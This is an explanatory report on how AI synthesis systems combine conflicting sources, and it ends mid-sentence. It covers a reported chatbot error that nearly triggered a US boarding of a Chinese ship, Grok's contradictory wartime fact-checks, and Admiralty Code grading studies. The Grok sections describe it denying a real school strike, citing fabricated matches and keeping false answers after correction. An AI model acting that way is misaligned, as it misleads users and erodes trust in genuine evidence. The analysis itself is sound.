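# Judging the reliability of AI systems that combine conflicting sources

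## What it means to combine conflicting sources

A synthesis system is an AI system that reads several sources and writes one account from them. Examples include search engines that answer in paragraphs, chatbots that look things up before replying, and many of the tools that intelligence analysts now use. The sources often disagree. Witnesses make mistakes, newspapers copy one another, and some governments publish falsehoods on purpose. The reader usually gets a single fluent text, which may or may not show the disagreement. Intelligence services combined conflicting sources by hand long before computers did, and they developed procedures for grading sources, comparing explanations and expressing doubt. How much a reader should trust the system's account depends on what happens at each step between the sources and the finished text.

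### The Chinese ship incident

Lillis and Cohen (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026) reported that an alarming intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It included a false statement, supplied by a chatbot, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

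The shipping journalist Mike Schuler gives the fullest retelling of the steps in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in that region, queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information, which anyone can obtain, with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. It misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

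Commanders took the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which describes the document as "formatted like any other". Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the planned operation. They learned that the analyst had produced it with AI, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

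This entire account, including the finding that the chatbot was wrong, comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that nobody has identified the chatbot or established whether it was a commercial or government product. Outsiders therefore cannot ask the same system the same question to see whether it errs again.

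Even the number of witnesses needs to be checked carefully. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long extract from CNN's text, which attributes each detail separately. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. Three people therefore support the two details, with one supporting both. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the aircraft detail to "the two other sources", which makes four people. This small error credits CNN's fourth source with a detail that CNN did not attribute to that person.

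Other retellings moved further from the original. CNN wrote that officials discovered the use of AI, while the Jerusalem Post credited the discovery to a special operations command analyst, which would mean that the analyst had uncovered their own use of the chatbot. CNN attributed the misidentification to the chatbot, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed it to the analyst in its summary line. Readers will therefore get different answers about whether the machine or the person went wrong, depending on which report they read. Professional journalists made these errors while working from a single clear text, within about a day of its publication.

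Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations. They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts, according to a news release from Reed's office carried by Targeted News Service on 21 September. Their letter appears to add little independent support for the story, even though it comes from senior members of the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees. The passage quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) refers to "a public report" of the aborted operation and to "potential AI-hallucination", the usual term for AI output that has no basis in its sources. The senators may know more from classified briefings, but nothing in the quoted letter indicates that they do, and IANS notes that the material they released does not independently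 establish the incidents.

Independent confirmation means agreement between sources that did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin. By that definition, the newspapers, the trade press and the senators add no independent confirmation to CNN's four sources. A system that counted them as separate witnesses would make the error called circular reporting, in which one claim repeated through several channels is mistaken for several confirmations. The four sources might also share an origin, such as one internal briefing, and CNN's description of them as "familiar with the episode" does not show whether they do.

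### From source to reader

The chatbot in the ship case answered from material on a particular cargo. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers using documents fetched for the question as well as its training. A deep research agent also plans its own searches, reads many documents and writes a cited report. Much of what these systems read is the raw material of open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information such as news, social media, satellite images and ship-tracking data. Both sides in a conflict can use OSINT. Schuler also describes an Iran-linked actor who used Anthropic's Claude models to help build software that tracked US naval positions from public information, until Anthropic disrupted the effort.

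Every synthesis starts with an event that somebody observes, or claims to observe, and reports. Other people then copy, translate and shorten the report and give it a new headline, as the newspapers did with CNN's story. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people or machines did to it on the way. When someone copies a report without its attribution, later readers lose part of that record and may be unable to recover it.

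The system begins to influence the account when it searches for documents. It reads only some of those available, and the ones it leaves unread cannot affect the account, however good they are. The candidate pool is the fixed set of documents the system could have read for a question. Comparing this pool with what the system read shows whether evidence is missing from the account because it did not exist or because the system missed it, which the finished text alone cannot show.

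The system then has to weigh what it found. Intelligence services make two separate judgments when they do this. Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted, judged by its record and its access to the facts. Information credibility is how believable a particular report is, whoever made it. The two can differ, as when a careful newspaper prints a false story, so a single grade for both would lose information. The Admiralty Code, a military grading system, uses a letter for the source and a number for the report.

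Weighing reports also means asking which ones are independent and how strongly each bears on the claim. The likelihood ratio measures that strength as how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a government would announce an enemy attack whether or not one had happened, its announcement has a ratio close to one and should hardly change anybody's mind. Some sources are worse than uninformative because someone wrote them to mislead the people or machines that would read them.

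More than one explanation usually fits the evidence. Analysts who settle on a favorite early tend to interpret later reports in light of it. Intelligence services have tried to counter this with structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. An AI system can also follow such a procedure, or at least produce text that looks as if it did.

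The system then writes its answer, making choices that are not visible in a fluent paragraph. It can report a dispute or hide it. It can also commit false balance by presenting a weakly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. It can attach citations, though a cited page may not support the sentence. It can also state how likely a claim is. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true, so about 70 percent of the claims that a well-calibrated system rates as 70 percent likely turn out to be true. Analytic confidence is a separate measure of how good the evidence behind a judgment is. Readers need to know both, because an analyst can rate an event as 50 percent likely on excellent evidence or as nearly certain on one unreliable report.

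In the last stage, the reader may check the account, or may act on it because it looks like earlier accounts that were right. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed cargo analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If so, the second use of AI added no false facts but did harm by removing the signs that would have prompted somebody to check the first.

### Three questions about a synthesis

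Judging whether a synthesis is reliable means answering at least three questions: whether the account is true, whether it follows from its sources, and whether it shows how far a reader should trust it. Each question needs its own answer, because a system can do well on any one of them and badly on the others.

An AI system's output can be supported by its sources and still be false. The senators' letter also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. If those reports are right, the platform may have processed its data correctly and still produced false output because the data was old. Conversely, if the Chinese ship had turned out to be carrying weapons components, the chatbot's answer would have been true, but unsupported unless something in the material indicated that cargo.

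Establishing what was in the ship's hold required inspecting the cargo or sufficiently reliable records of it, but an investigator could check whether the chatbot's answer followed from its source material with that material alone. The public record contains almost nothing that would allow this check. Schuler, Geo News and the Maritime Executive all describe the inputs by type, and none of them names a document. The chatbot may have misread a correct manifest, faithfully repeated a mistake in the intelligence it received, or invented the connection. The Maritime Executive wrote that it "made up a conclusion", which is a firmer diagnosis than CNN's statement that the chatbot inaccurately identified the material. The cause matters for preventing a repeat, because a more capable model might avoid a misreading but would help much less with a bad record that showed no sign of being wrong.

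From the page alone, a reader can begin to answer only one of the three questions, whether an account shows how far to trust it. Officials had to dig to learn of the chatbot's part, which suggests that the report did not disclose it prominently, if at all. A better report could have marked the cargo identification as a chatbot's inference, named the documents behind it and given it a probability. The identification would still have been false, but a commander reading it would have had a reason to ask for the manifest before aircraft took off. Honest labeling is therefore useful even in a system that makes few mistakes.

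American policy includes parts of this idea but no common way of applying it. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, as Schuler notes, yet CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The senators asked for stricter tradecraft standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies distribute. This would require the output to be true, which is a demanding standard because human analysts make errors too. CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and worried that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept a machine's conclusions without enough checking.

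Attribution changes what makes a sentence true. "CNN reported that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship" is true whatever happened at sea, but without "CNN reported that", the sentence is true only if CNN's sources were right. A synthesis system chooses whether to attribute its claims in almost every line it writes. If it always attributes them, it can avoid stating falsehoods while telling its reader very little about the world.

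### An invented example: the fuel depot

The ship case is real but hard to take apart, because so much of it is secret. An invented case has the advantage that all the evidence is in view. A fuel depot explodes, and five reports about the cause appear:

- **Report A.** A ministry says that a missile struck the depot.
- **Report B.** A news agency repeats the ministry's statement.
- **Report C.** A social media channel repeats the news agency.
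- **Report D.** Independent satellite analysts find that the fire began inside a tank.
- **Report E.** A worker says that a pump caught fire.

These five reports are the whole candidate pool. A reader asks a synthesis system what caused the explosion.

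## Errors in open-source intelligence, with and without AI

A synthesis system reporting on the fuel depot fire could place it in the wrong town or year, name a culprit too early, reject genuine satellite images as fakes, or drop a qualification while shortening a report. People working with open-source material made all of these errors before chatbots existed and still make them, so a fair judgment of AI should compare its errors with theirs.

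### The missing student and the Boston bombing

On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI released photographs of two suspects. Users of Twitter and the discussion site Reddit thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing since 16 March. The only evidence that he was the suspect was this resemblance and his unexplained absence.

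Accounts differ on when the theory spread. WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013) dates a Reddit post showing the two faces side by side to very early on Friday, 19 April. Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* reports that the family was already receiving accusing calls and messages at about 7:30 p.m. on Thursday. If both are right, the theory was circulating before that post.

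According to KPBS (2013), messages appeared online at around 3 a.m. on Friday saying that police had named Sunil Tripathi over their radio. A Twitter user named Greg Hughes listed two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Tripathi. The Columbia Journalism Review traced the first name to a garbled version of a real police transmission. An officer had mentioned somebody called Mulugeta in a matter unrelated to the bombing and had spelled out the surname, "M as in Mike". Nobody on the radio had mentioned Tripathi. The tweet may have been more convincing because anyone who had been listening could recognize one of the two names.

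Professional journalists then spread the claim. According to Longreads, a reporter for a Hartford television station repeated it seven minutes after Hughes, and his tweet got more than 1,000 retweets within minutes. Andrew Kaczynski of BuzzFeed sent it to 90,000 followers and added that Reddit had been right "per the police scanner", treating the scanner as a separate check on Reddit. It is still unclear where Hughes got Tripathi's name. He may have taken it from the Reddit speculation, which would make this a case of circular reporting. Tripathi's sister told KPBS that she had received 58 calls from the media in just over an hour.

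The correction came about three hours after the scanner tweets, when police released the names of the real suspects, according to WGBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013). By then the family had faced accusations for more than ten hours, since the previous evening. The following Monday, Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologized for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation" in a statement that Hern reprinted in *Reddit matures, and apologises* (2013). Traditional editing had offered limited protection that week. The New York Post put the faces of two innocent young athletes on its front page, according to Vice.

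The theory about Tripathi was dropped once the real bombers were identified, so nobody had to disprove it. This happened quickly in Boston only because police were already closing in on the bombers. DiResta, in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*, describes a later case in which internet users accused another innocent student. Police took days to identify the perpetrator, and some of the accusers then quietly deleted their posts.

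### Live flight data and the planes that never reached Iran

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that Chinese aircraft had landed in Iran with weapons. They cited screenshots from Flightradar24, a website that displays live aircraft positions. The screenshots seemed to show flights by Cargolux, a Luxembourg cargo airline, arriving in Iran on 14, 15 and 16 June.

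Nathan Gallo of France 24 asked the website's operators about the aircraft icons over Iran, and they explained that the icons were estimates. The site displays them when a user clicks on a flight, to show where the plane should be heading, and marks estimated positions with a black trail. Gallo found no posted screenshot that showed an aircraft bound for Iran. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* published the explanation within about two weeks of the first flight.

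Flightradar24 had labeled its data properly, but people shared screenshots that showed the icon without the key to the colors. An AI system that summarized the same screen could make the same mistake by reporting a plane's estimated position as its actual position.

The case for giving more people access to live data is still strong. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how analysts used public tracking data to spot a slowdown in tanker traffic around the Strait of Hormuz in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. Kate McDonald of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used commercial satellite images to find damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and at a Saudi oil refinery. Without such data, the public would have relied much more on the warring governments for these facts. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling,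 memes and deepfakes* that new restrictions by satellite companies had significantly delayed verification.

A dashboard that shows flight tracks, ship positions and headlines on one screen would give access to people who could not assemble the feeds themselves, and AI coding tools make one easy to build. But if its builder treated measured and estimated positions alike, every user would get the same false impression. Labeling each icon as measured or estimated would prevent that error. Judging whether the movements mean anything would still take someone who knows how ships and planes normally behave in the area.

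### One fake airport, 312 answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X, formerly Twitter. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, examined how Grok handled such requests in wartime. The lab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025 and used another AI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

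An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which the uploader presented as Tel Aviv's, drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader challenged others to check it with Grok and tagged the chatbot himself. Grok replied that the video was "likely fabricated". Other users then asked Grok about the video 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Its answers conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. In some, Grok said the damage was real and attributed it to a Houthi missile attack in May. In others, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and in a few it cited text in the video reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

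Human volunteers supplied the correction through X's Community Notes program. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once enough raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Before a note appeared on the airport video, 31 percent of Grok's replies confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. DFRLab found the note in a screenshot from 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and did so 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic. Some later replies still treated the video as real.

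Those percentages describe one viral post and are weak evidence of Grok's overall error rate. They also show a difference from Boston, where each journalist published one wrong statement that others could find and challenge. Grok gave hundreds of separate answers to nearly the same question. Most of the early replies avoided the mistake, but a user who received a wrong one had no way of knowing that the next person had received the opposite answer.

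The evidence behind the answers was also weak. Grok accepted another generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN had reported Iranian attacks on the city. Those reports were accurate, but their likelihood ratio for this video was close to one, since they would have appeared whether it was real or fake. Reporters at the German broadcaster BR24 examined the footage itself when they checked a video of wrecked planes at an Israeli airport, which may be the one DFRLab studied. They found passenger windows floating in front of holes in the fuselage and the same ambulance driving through the frame twice.

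Grok did better with a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently declined to confirm the rumor. The claim involved no picture to interpret, and Grok could search for supporting reports and find none.

### Real footage from Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 170, and most of the dead were children. A video of crowds outside the ruined building spread on X, and users asked Grok where it came from.

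*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) collected three incompatible answers that Grok gave about the video in roughly one day. Grok told some users that the video showed the aftermath of a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It told others that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later it gave some users the correct answer. When somebody asked for proof of the Peshawar version, Grok linked to an NBC News broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. After a user pointed this out, Grok listed supposed matches, including a silver car, and also denied that a strike on an Iranian school had taken place.

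People had already done the work that would have settled the question. Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, matched the building to coordinates in Minab and posted them on the day of the strike. Broadcasters in the Eurovision network found the school on satellite images next to two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they identified by their Farsi signs. They then compared the site with eyewitness videos.

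The false answers lasted longer. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that Grok repeated the Kabul error "for hours" and called the news reports a hoax. A columnist in Ara (2026) complained that Grok's correction about a video from the Spanish news agency EFE never spread as the mistake had, but gave no figures. Although the true location was public within a day, the Peshawar story was still circulating on 4 March, four days after the strike, when the German broadcaster DW rebutted it in *Fact check* (2026).

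The errors may have come partly from posts on X. Some users were already claiming that the strike had never happened, and RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* cites a finding by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that such posts appeared to shape Grok's answers. If so, Grok was repeating a rumor from X back to X users and presenting it as a fact-check.

Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves for the victims. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) found that Grok told some users that images of the graves came from Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave others a different explanation. People made a separate error by claiming that AI had generated the photograph. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) attributes this claim to accounts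 in the Iranian diaspora opposition and reports that later verification confirmed the picture as authentic. Alimardani, who works on AI and evidence at the human rights organization WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that people who dismissed images from Minab relied on remarks such as "The lighting is too good" rather than any forensic method.

Grok sometimes kept its answer even when users gave it better evidence. After Israeli strikes on Tehran in March, a real video showed fire running along the drainage canals of a boulevard. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added moderation notes and posted the 2017 footage for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer. In a reply quoted by RTÉ, Grok acknowledged the strikes on Tehran's oil depots but still rejected the video, partly because no verified report described that exact scene. In the Tel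 Aviv case, Grok had accepted a fake because it matched news reports. Both judgments relied heavily on news coverage, but people most want answers in the first hours after an event, when coverage is thinnest.

The wording of a question also changed the answer. ASL19 reports that Grok, asked in English about a generated video of missiles raining down, called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that the chatbot guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He recommends asking it only to describe what is visible or read out any text, because "Is this real?" prompts it to guess about things the picture does not contain.

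### Which errors AI adds to

Nearly all of these AI cases come from one chatbot, and fact-checkers usually publish a case because the answer was wrong, so the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Nobody has measured how often people would have got the same questions wrong. The cases are more useful as evidence of how the errors happen.

AI has most clearly increased how often people reject real material as false. Before the school strike, Grok had assigned old dates to several authentic photographs of hunger in Gaza. It identified an Associated Press picture from July 2025 as a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, according to RTÉ, and an AFP picture from that August as a Yemeni child in 2018. A French lawmaker who shared the AFP photograph was then publicly accused of spreading disinformation. DW documented a similar case, in which users filled the replies to a genuine post with Grok's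 false statement that the pictures came from Yemen.

AI also causes this error without anyone consulting a chatbot. Because convincing fakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss a real photograph as fake. Researchers named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2018. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that notes mentioning AI rose from 1.5 percent of all Community Notes around the 2024 US election to 7 to 8 percent in early 2026, suggesting that suspicion has become more common. The count includes any note with a word such as "bot" or "ChatGPT", so it is a better measure of how often people mention AI than of how many posts are fake.

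People attributed footage to the wrong place or year long before chatbots existed. In June 2025, a TikTok user presented film of the American bombing of Baghdad in 2003 as an Iranian attack on Israel, and the Eurovision team exposed the false claim with a reverse image search and archive film. Chatbots add to these errors by giving wrong locations when asked. When a fire broke out at Glasgow's Central Station in March 2026, an X user said it was in Tel Aviv, and Grok gave the same wrong location.

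Chatbots can also help to find the right place, if somebody checks their answers. In *From London to Java*, British fact-checkers at Full Fact used coordinates from ChatGPT to match one clip in a compilation to a school in Indonesia. The coordinates did not fit the video they had set out to trace, and they double-checked everything the chatbot told them.

People seem to assign blame too early even without AI, which mainly speeds up the process. Social media users blamed Iran for the Minab strike by sharing a photograph of a crashed missile. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school* used the snow-capped mountains in the background to trace the picture to a dental clinic in Zanjan, more than 1,300 kilometers away. Later work by the New York Times, Reuters and Bellingcat, an investigative group, suggested that US forces had fired the missiles. A chatbot can repeat a premature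 accusation to thousands of people in an hour, but it cannot make the evidence available any sooner. DW's report of 4 March handled this delay well by giving the accusations and adding that nobody could yet verify them independently.

AI's effect on lost context is harder to judge, because few of these cases involve an AI summary. The clearest warning is the Chinese ship report, whose standard format apparently hid a chatbot's guess. Short verdicts carry a similar risk. Early in the 2026 war, the Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video of him speaking Farsi. RTVE found that the pictures were real but the voice was AI-generated, so either "real" or "fake" alone would have misled viewers.

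Detection tools help identify some fakes. Google's SynthID, which detects content made with Google's AI, confirmed that an image of a bloodstained schoolbag posted by an Iranian embassy was AI-generated. But Brookings reports that some open-source investigators have cited supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images as fake.

Chatbots also spread corrections when they can find them. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 mentions of its Persian-language fact-checking service, Factnameh, in Grok's replies by 8 April 2026, across 17 languages. Many supported correct answers about Minab. Grok mentioned Factnameh 147 times on the first day of the war, while RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on X that day, on all subjects. ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work reaches people, and it counted mentions without grading every answer. The report also cites a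 global survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

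## Grading sources and reports

The five reports on the fuel depot come from a ministry, a news agency, a social media channel, satellite analysts and a worker, and a careful reader would not give them equal weight. Intelligence services record such differences with the Admiralty Code, which grades the source with a letter and the report with a number. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Police forces and companies that track computer attacks also use it.

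### What the letters and numbers mean

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

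The letter depends on the source's history. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version in which a source gets a B if there is minor doubt about it but it has given valid information most of the time, and an E if it has a history of invalid information. A source with no history must get an F, even if it later turns out to be excellent.

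The number depends on how the report fits with what else the grader knows. Under an older NATO standard, a 1 requires support from a source that did not supply the existing information. A 5 means the report contradicts earlier information, and a 6 means the grader has nothing to compare it with. Both F and 6 record a lack of evidence, as Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains, so neither belongs at the bottom of its scale.

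Graders are supposed to judge the source's letter and the report's number separately, partly to prevent double counting. If a grader raises the number because the source has a good letter, a reader who sees both will credit the source twice.

Complete separation is hard to defend, though. If a B source reports something entirely new, the grader has nothing to compare it with and should write B6, yet most people would reasonably believe a usually reliable source. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, argues more generally that when nothing else is known about a report, its expected accuracy is the reliability of its source.

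### Grading the depot reports

Nothing in the five depot reports describes how the sources performed in the past, so a strict grader with only those reports would have to give every source an F. Suppose that two graders also know some history. The ministry has usually been accurate about accidents, but three of its last five claims of enemy attack were false. The news agency has a long record of accurate reporting. The social media channel opened last week. The satellite analysts have published a dozen findings, nearly all of them right. The worker has never spoken to outsiders before. Both graders could be careful and still produce these grades:

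| Report | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ministry: a missile struck the depot | C4 | D3 |
| B. News agency repeats the ministry | B4 | D3 |
| C. Social media channel repeats the agency | F4 | D3 |
| D. Satellite analysts: the fire began inside a tank | B2 | B3 |
| E. Worker: a pump caught fire | C2 | F3 |

Grader 1 gives the ministry a C for its overall record, while Grader 2 looks only at its claims of attack and gives it a D. The code has one letter per source and no rule about which part of the record matters. The graders also disagree about the worker, because Grader 1 gives credit for having been at the depot while Grader 2 requires a reporting history.

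The two graders' numbers differ because they interpret the satellite finding differently. Grader 1 thinks a fire inside a tank and a fire in a pump both suggest an accident, so the two reports support each other and count against the missile. Grader 2 replies that a missile could also start a fire inside a tank, and that a pump and a tank are different places.

The news agency causes the most serious problem. Its good record justifies a high grade for the claim that the ministry blames a missile, but that record is nearly irrelevant to the claim that a missile struck, because the agency added nothing to what the ministry said. Grader 1 has given a B to a claim that originally came from the ministry. Graders can avoid this kind of disagreement by writing down the exact claim and its original source before they choose a letter.

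### How officers used the code

In the earliest of these tests, Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that soldiers gave to short field reports during a US Army exercise. Samet summarizes their results. Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. Among those that did, 87 percent had a letter and a number in the same position on their scales, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent, so someone who guessed B2 every time without reading the reports would have matched the grader that often.

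The graders were not necessarily careless. Reliable sources do send more true reports, and an army's own units in an exercise may well be usually reliable. But a grade that hardly varies does little to help a commander choose between reports.

Baker and Mace then compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with their instructors' answers. The officers' letters differed from the instructors' about 15 percent of the time, and their numbers about 49 percent. A flow diagram of simple questions did not improve the officers' ratings. Judging how a report fits with other evidence therefore seems much harder than judging a source's record, at least when somebody supplies the record.

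Samet studied how readers interpret grades. He tested 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, the captains imagined two reports predicting attacks on different camps and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 and C1. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the camp in the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

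The captains also gave a probability for each combination of letter and number, except those with F or 6. On average, they thought an A1 report was 96 percent likely to be true, a B2 report 81 percent and an E5 report 14 percent. They gave E1 75 percent but A5 only 38 percent, so the number affected their estimates much more than the letter did. Two steps down in the letter had about the same effect as one step down in the number.

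The captains ranked the grades in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains, where 1 would mean identical orders. They agreed much less about the probabilities the grades implied. Their probabilities for information from a "fairly reliable" source ranged from 40 to 80 percent, as did those for "possibly true" information. A grader could write C3 with 45 percent in mind and a commander could read it as 75 percent, without either noticing. Samet also excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because they gave incoherent answers, so disagreement among ordinary users is probably wider.

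Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and number as independent, as the Army's manual required. On average, the other 27 thought the most likely number was the one in the same position as the letter, such as a 3 for a C source. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments separately.

### When the letter and number disagree

Two recent experiments, funded by Canadian defense programs, repeated parts of this work with more people. The first tested 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), and the second tested 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades, including matching ones such as A1 and E5 and conflicting ones such as A5 and E1. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They made most of these ratings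 twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person was.

The letter and number had roughly equal effects overall, unlike in Samet's study. The analysts rated E1 reports as more accurate than A5 reports, but showed no significant preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. Members of the public showed no significant preference in any of the three pairs when rating accuracy. Samet's captains had imagined an attack on a camp, while the newer participants saw only the codes, which may explain part of the difference. The wording for a 1 had also changed from "confirmed by other sources" to "completely credible", but that cannot explain the result for C5 and E3, which does not involve a 1.

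The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the source in all three pairs, and the public did so in two of them. If a synthesis system asks users whether they "trust" a report, they may therefore judge the source even when the question is meant to be about the claim.

The experiments also corrected a 2023 finding by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu that people were more consistent when the letter and number matched than when they conflicted. The newer work, by an overlapping team, found that analysts were most consistent on grades between these extremes, such as A3 and C1, and least consistent on matching grades. In a reanalysis of the 2023 data, error was also lowest for the in-between grades.

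The scoring method caused the reversal. The 2023 measure tends to produce small errors for judgments close to 0 or 100, where those for matching grades such as A1 and E5 usually fall. The new measure mildly penalizes extreme judgments, so it may be slightly biased against matching grades. C3 allows a fairer comparison because it is a matching grade whose judgments, like those for conflicting grades, fall near the middle. In the 2023 data, its average error was 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may confuse readers a little, but these samples are too small to be sure.

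Analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar answers. This is weak evidence that training makes no difference, because only 62 percent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

### Replacing the code or keeping it

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, argued in 2019 that fixed scales of this kind hide subjectivity. For example, in the 2021 version of the scale, a B source leaves "minor doubt", a C source "doubt" and a D source "significant doubt". Choosing between these grades is a personal judgment, but the letter looks like a measurement, and the reader cannot see how the grader chose it.

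They proposed that graders state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and that guidance depend on the context instead of applying the same scale to every report. The guidance includes a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves. For the depot, useful questions would include whether the ministry had access to the site, how it has described earlier fires and what it would gain from blaming an enemy. These questions would help little with a satellite image, for which the grader needs to know the date, the resolution and who interpreted it.

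Samet had reached a similar conclusion more than forty years earlier. He suggested a single number for how likely a report was to be true, which would already take the source into account. The service would still keep a record of each source's performance, mainly to decide which sources to use. He expected "formidable problems" in getting well-calibrated numbers from graders.

The case for the short code is mostly practical. It takes two characters, fits on a crowded message form and lets different services compare reports without reading long explanations. In the practitioner manual *Source Reliability*, anpa1200 says that the notation "is not mathematical" and defends it as a prompt that makes analysts explain the weight they give to a claim. This answers part of Irwin and Mandel's criticism, but only if analysts write the explanation down. A common code is also less of an advantage than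 it seems, because numbers can cross language barriers too, an argument NATO's own military analysts made for a numerical scale in 1970.

A better reason to keep the letter is that readers can revise it. If a service learns that a trusted informant has been working for the enemy, it can find and reconsider every report with that informant's letter. A single probability mixes the informant's reputation with the other evidence, and the two are hard to separate afterward. Icard proposes a different short code that combines three types of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three types of content (true, indeterminate or false). Each of the nine combinations has its own description, so a reader would not have to work out what an A5 means.

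A grader could use both the code and the probability, writing "D3, 40 percent" for the ministry's missile claim and adding a sentence about its record on attacks. This would seriously slow down a person with hundreds of reports to grade, but would slow a machine only slightly.

### Turning a grade into a likelihood ratio

A synthesis system that calculates how likely a claim is needs a likelihood ratio for each report, to show how strongly the report bears on the claim. A grade does not supply one. At best, it suggests how likely the claim is after the report has arrived, and that also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. The relationship is:

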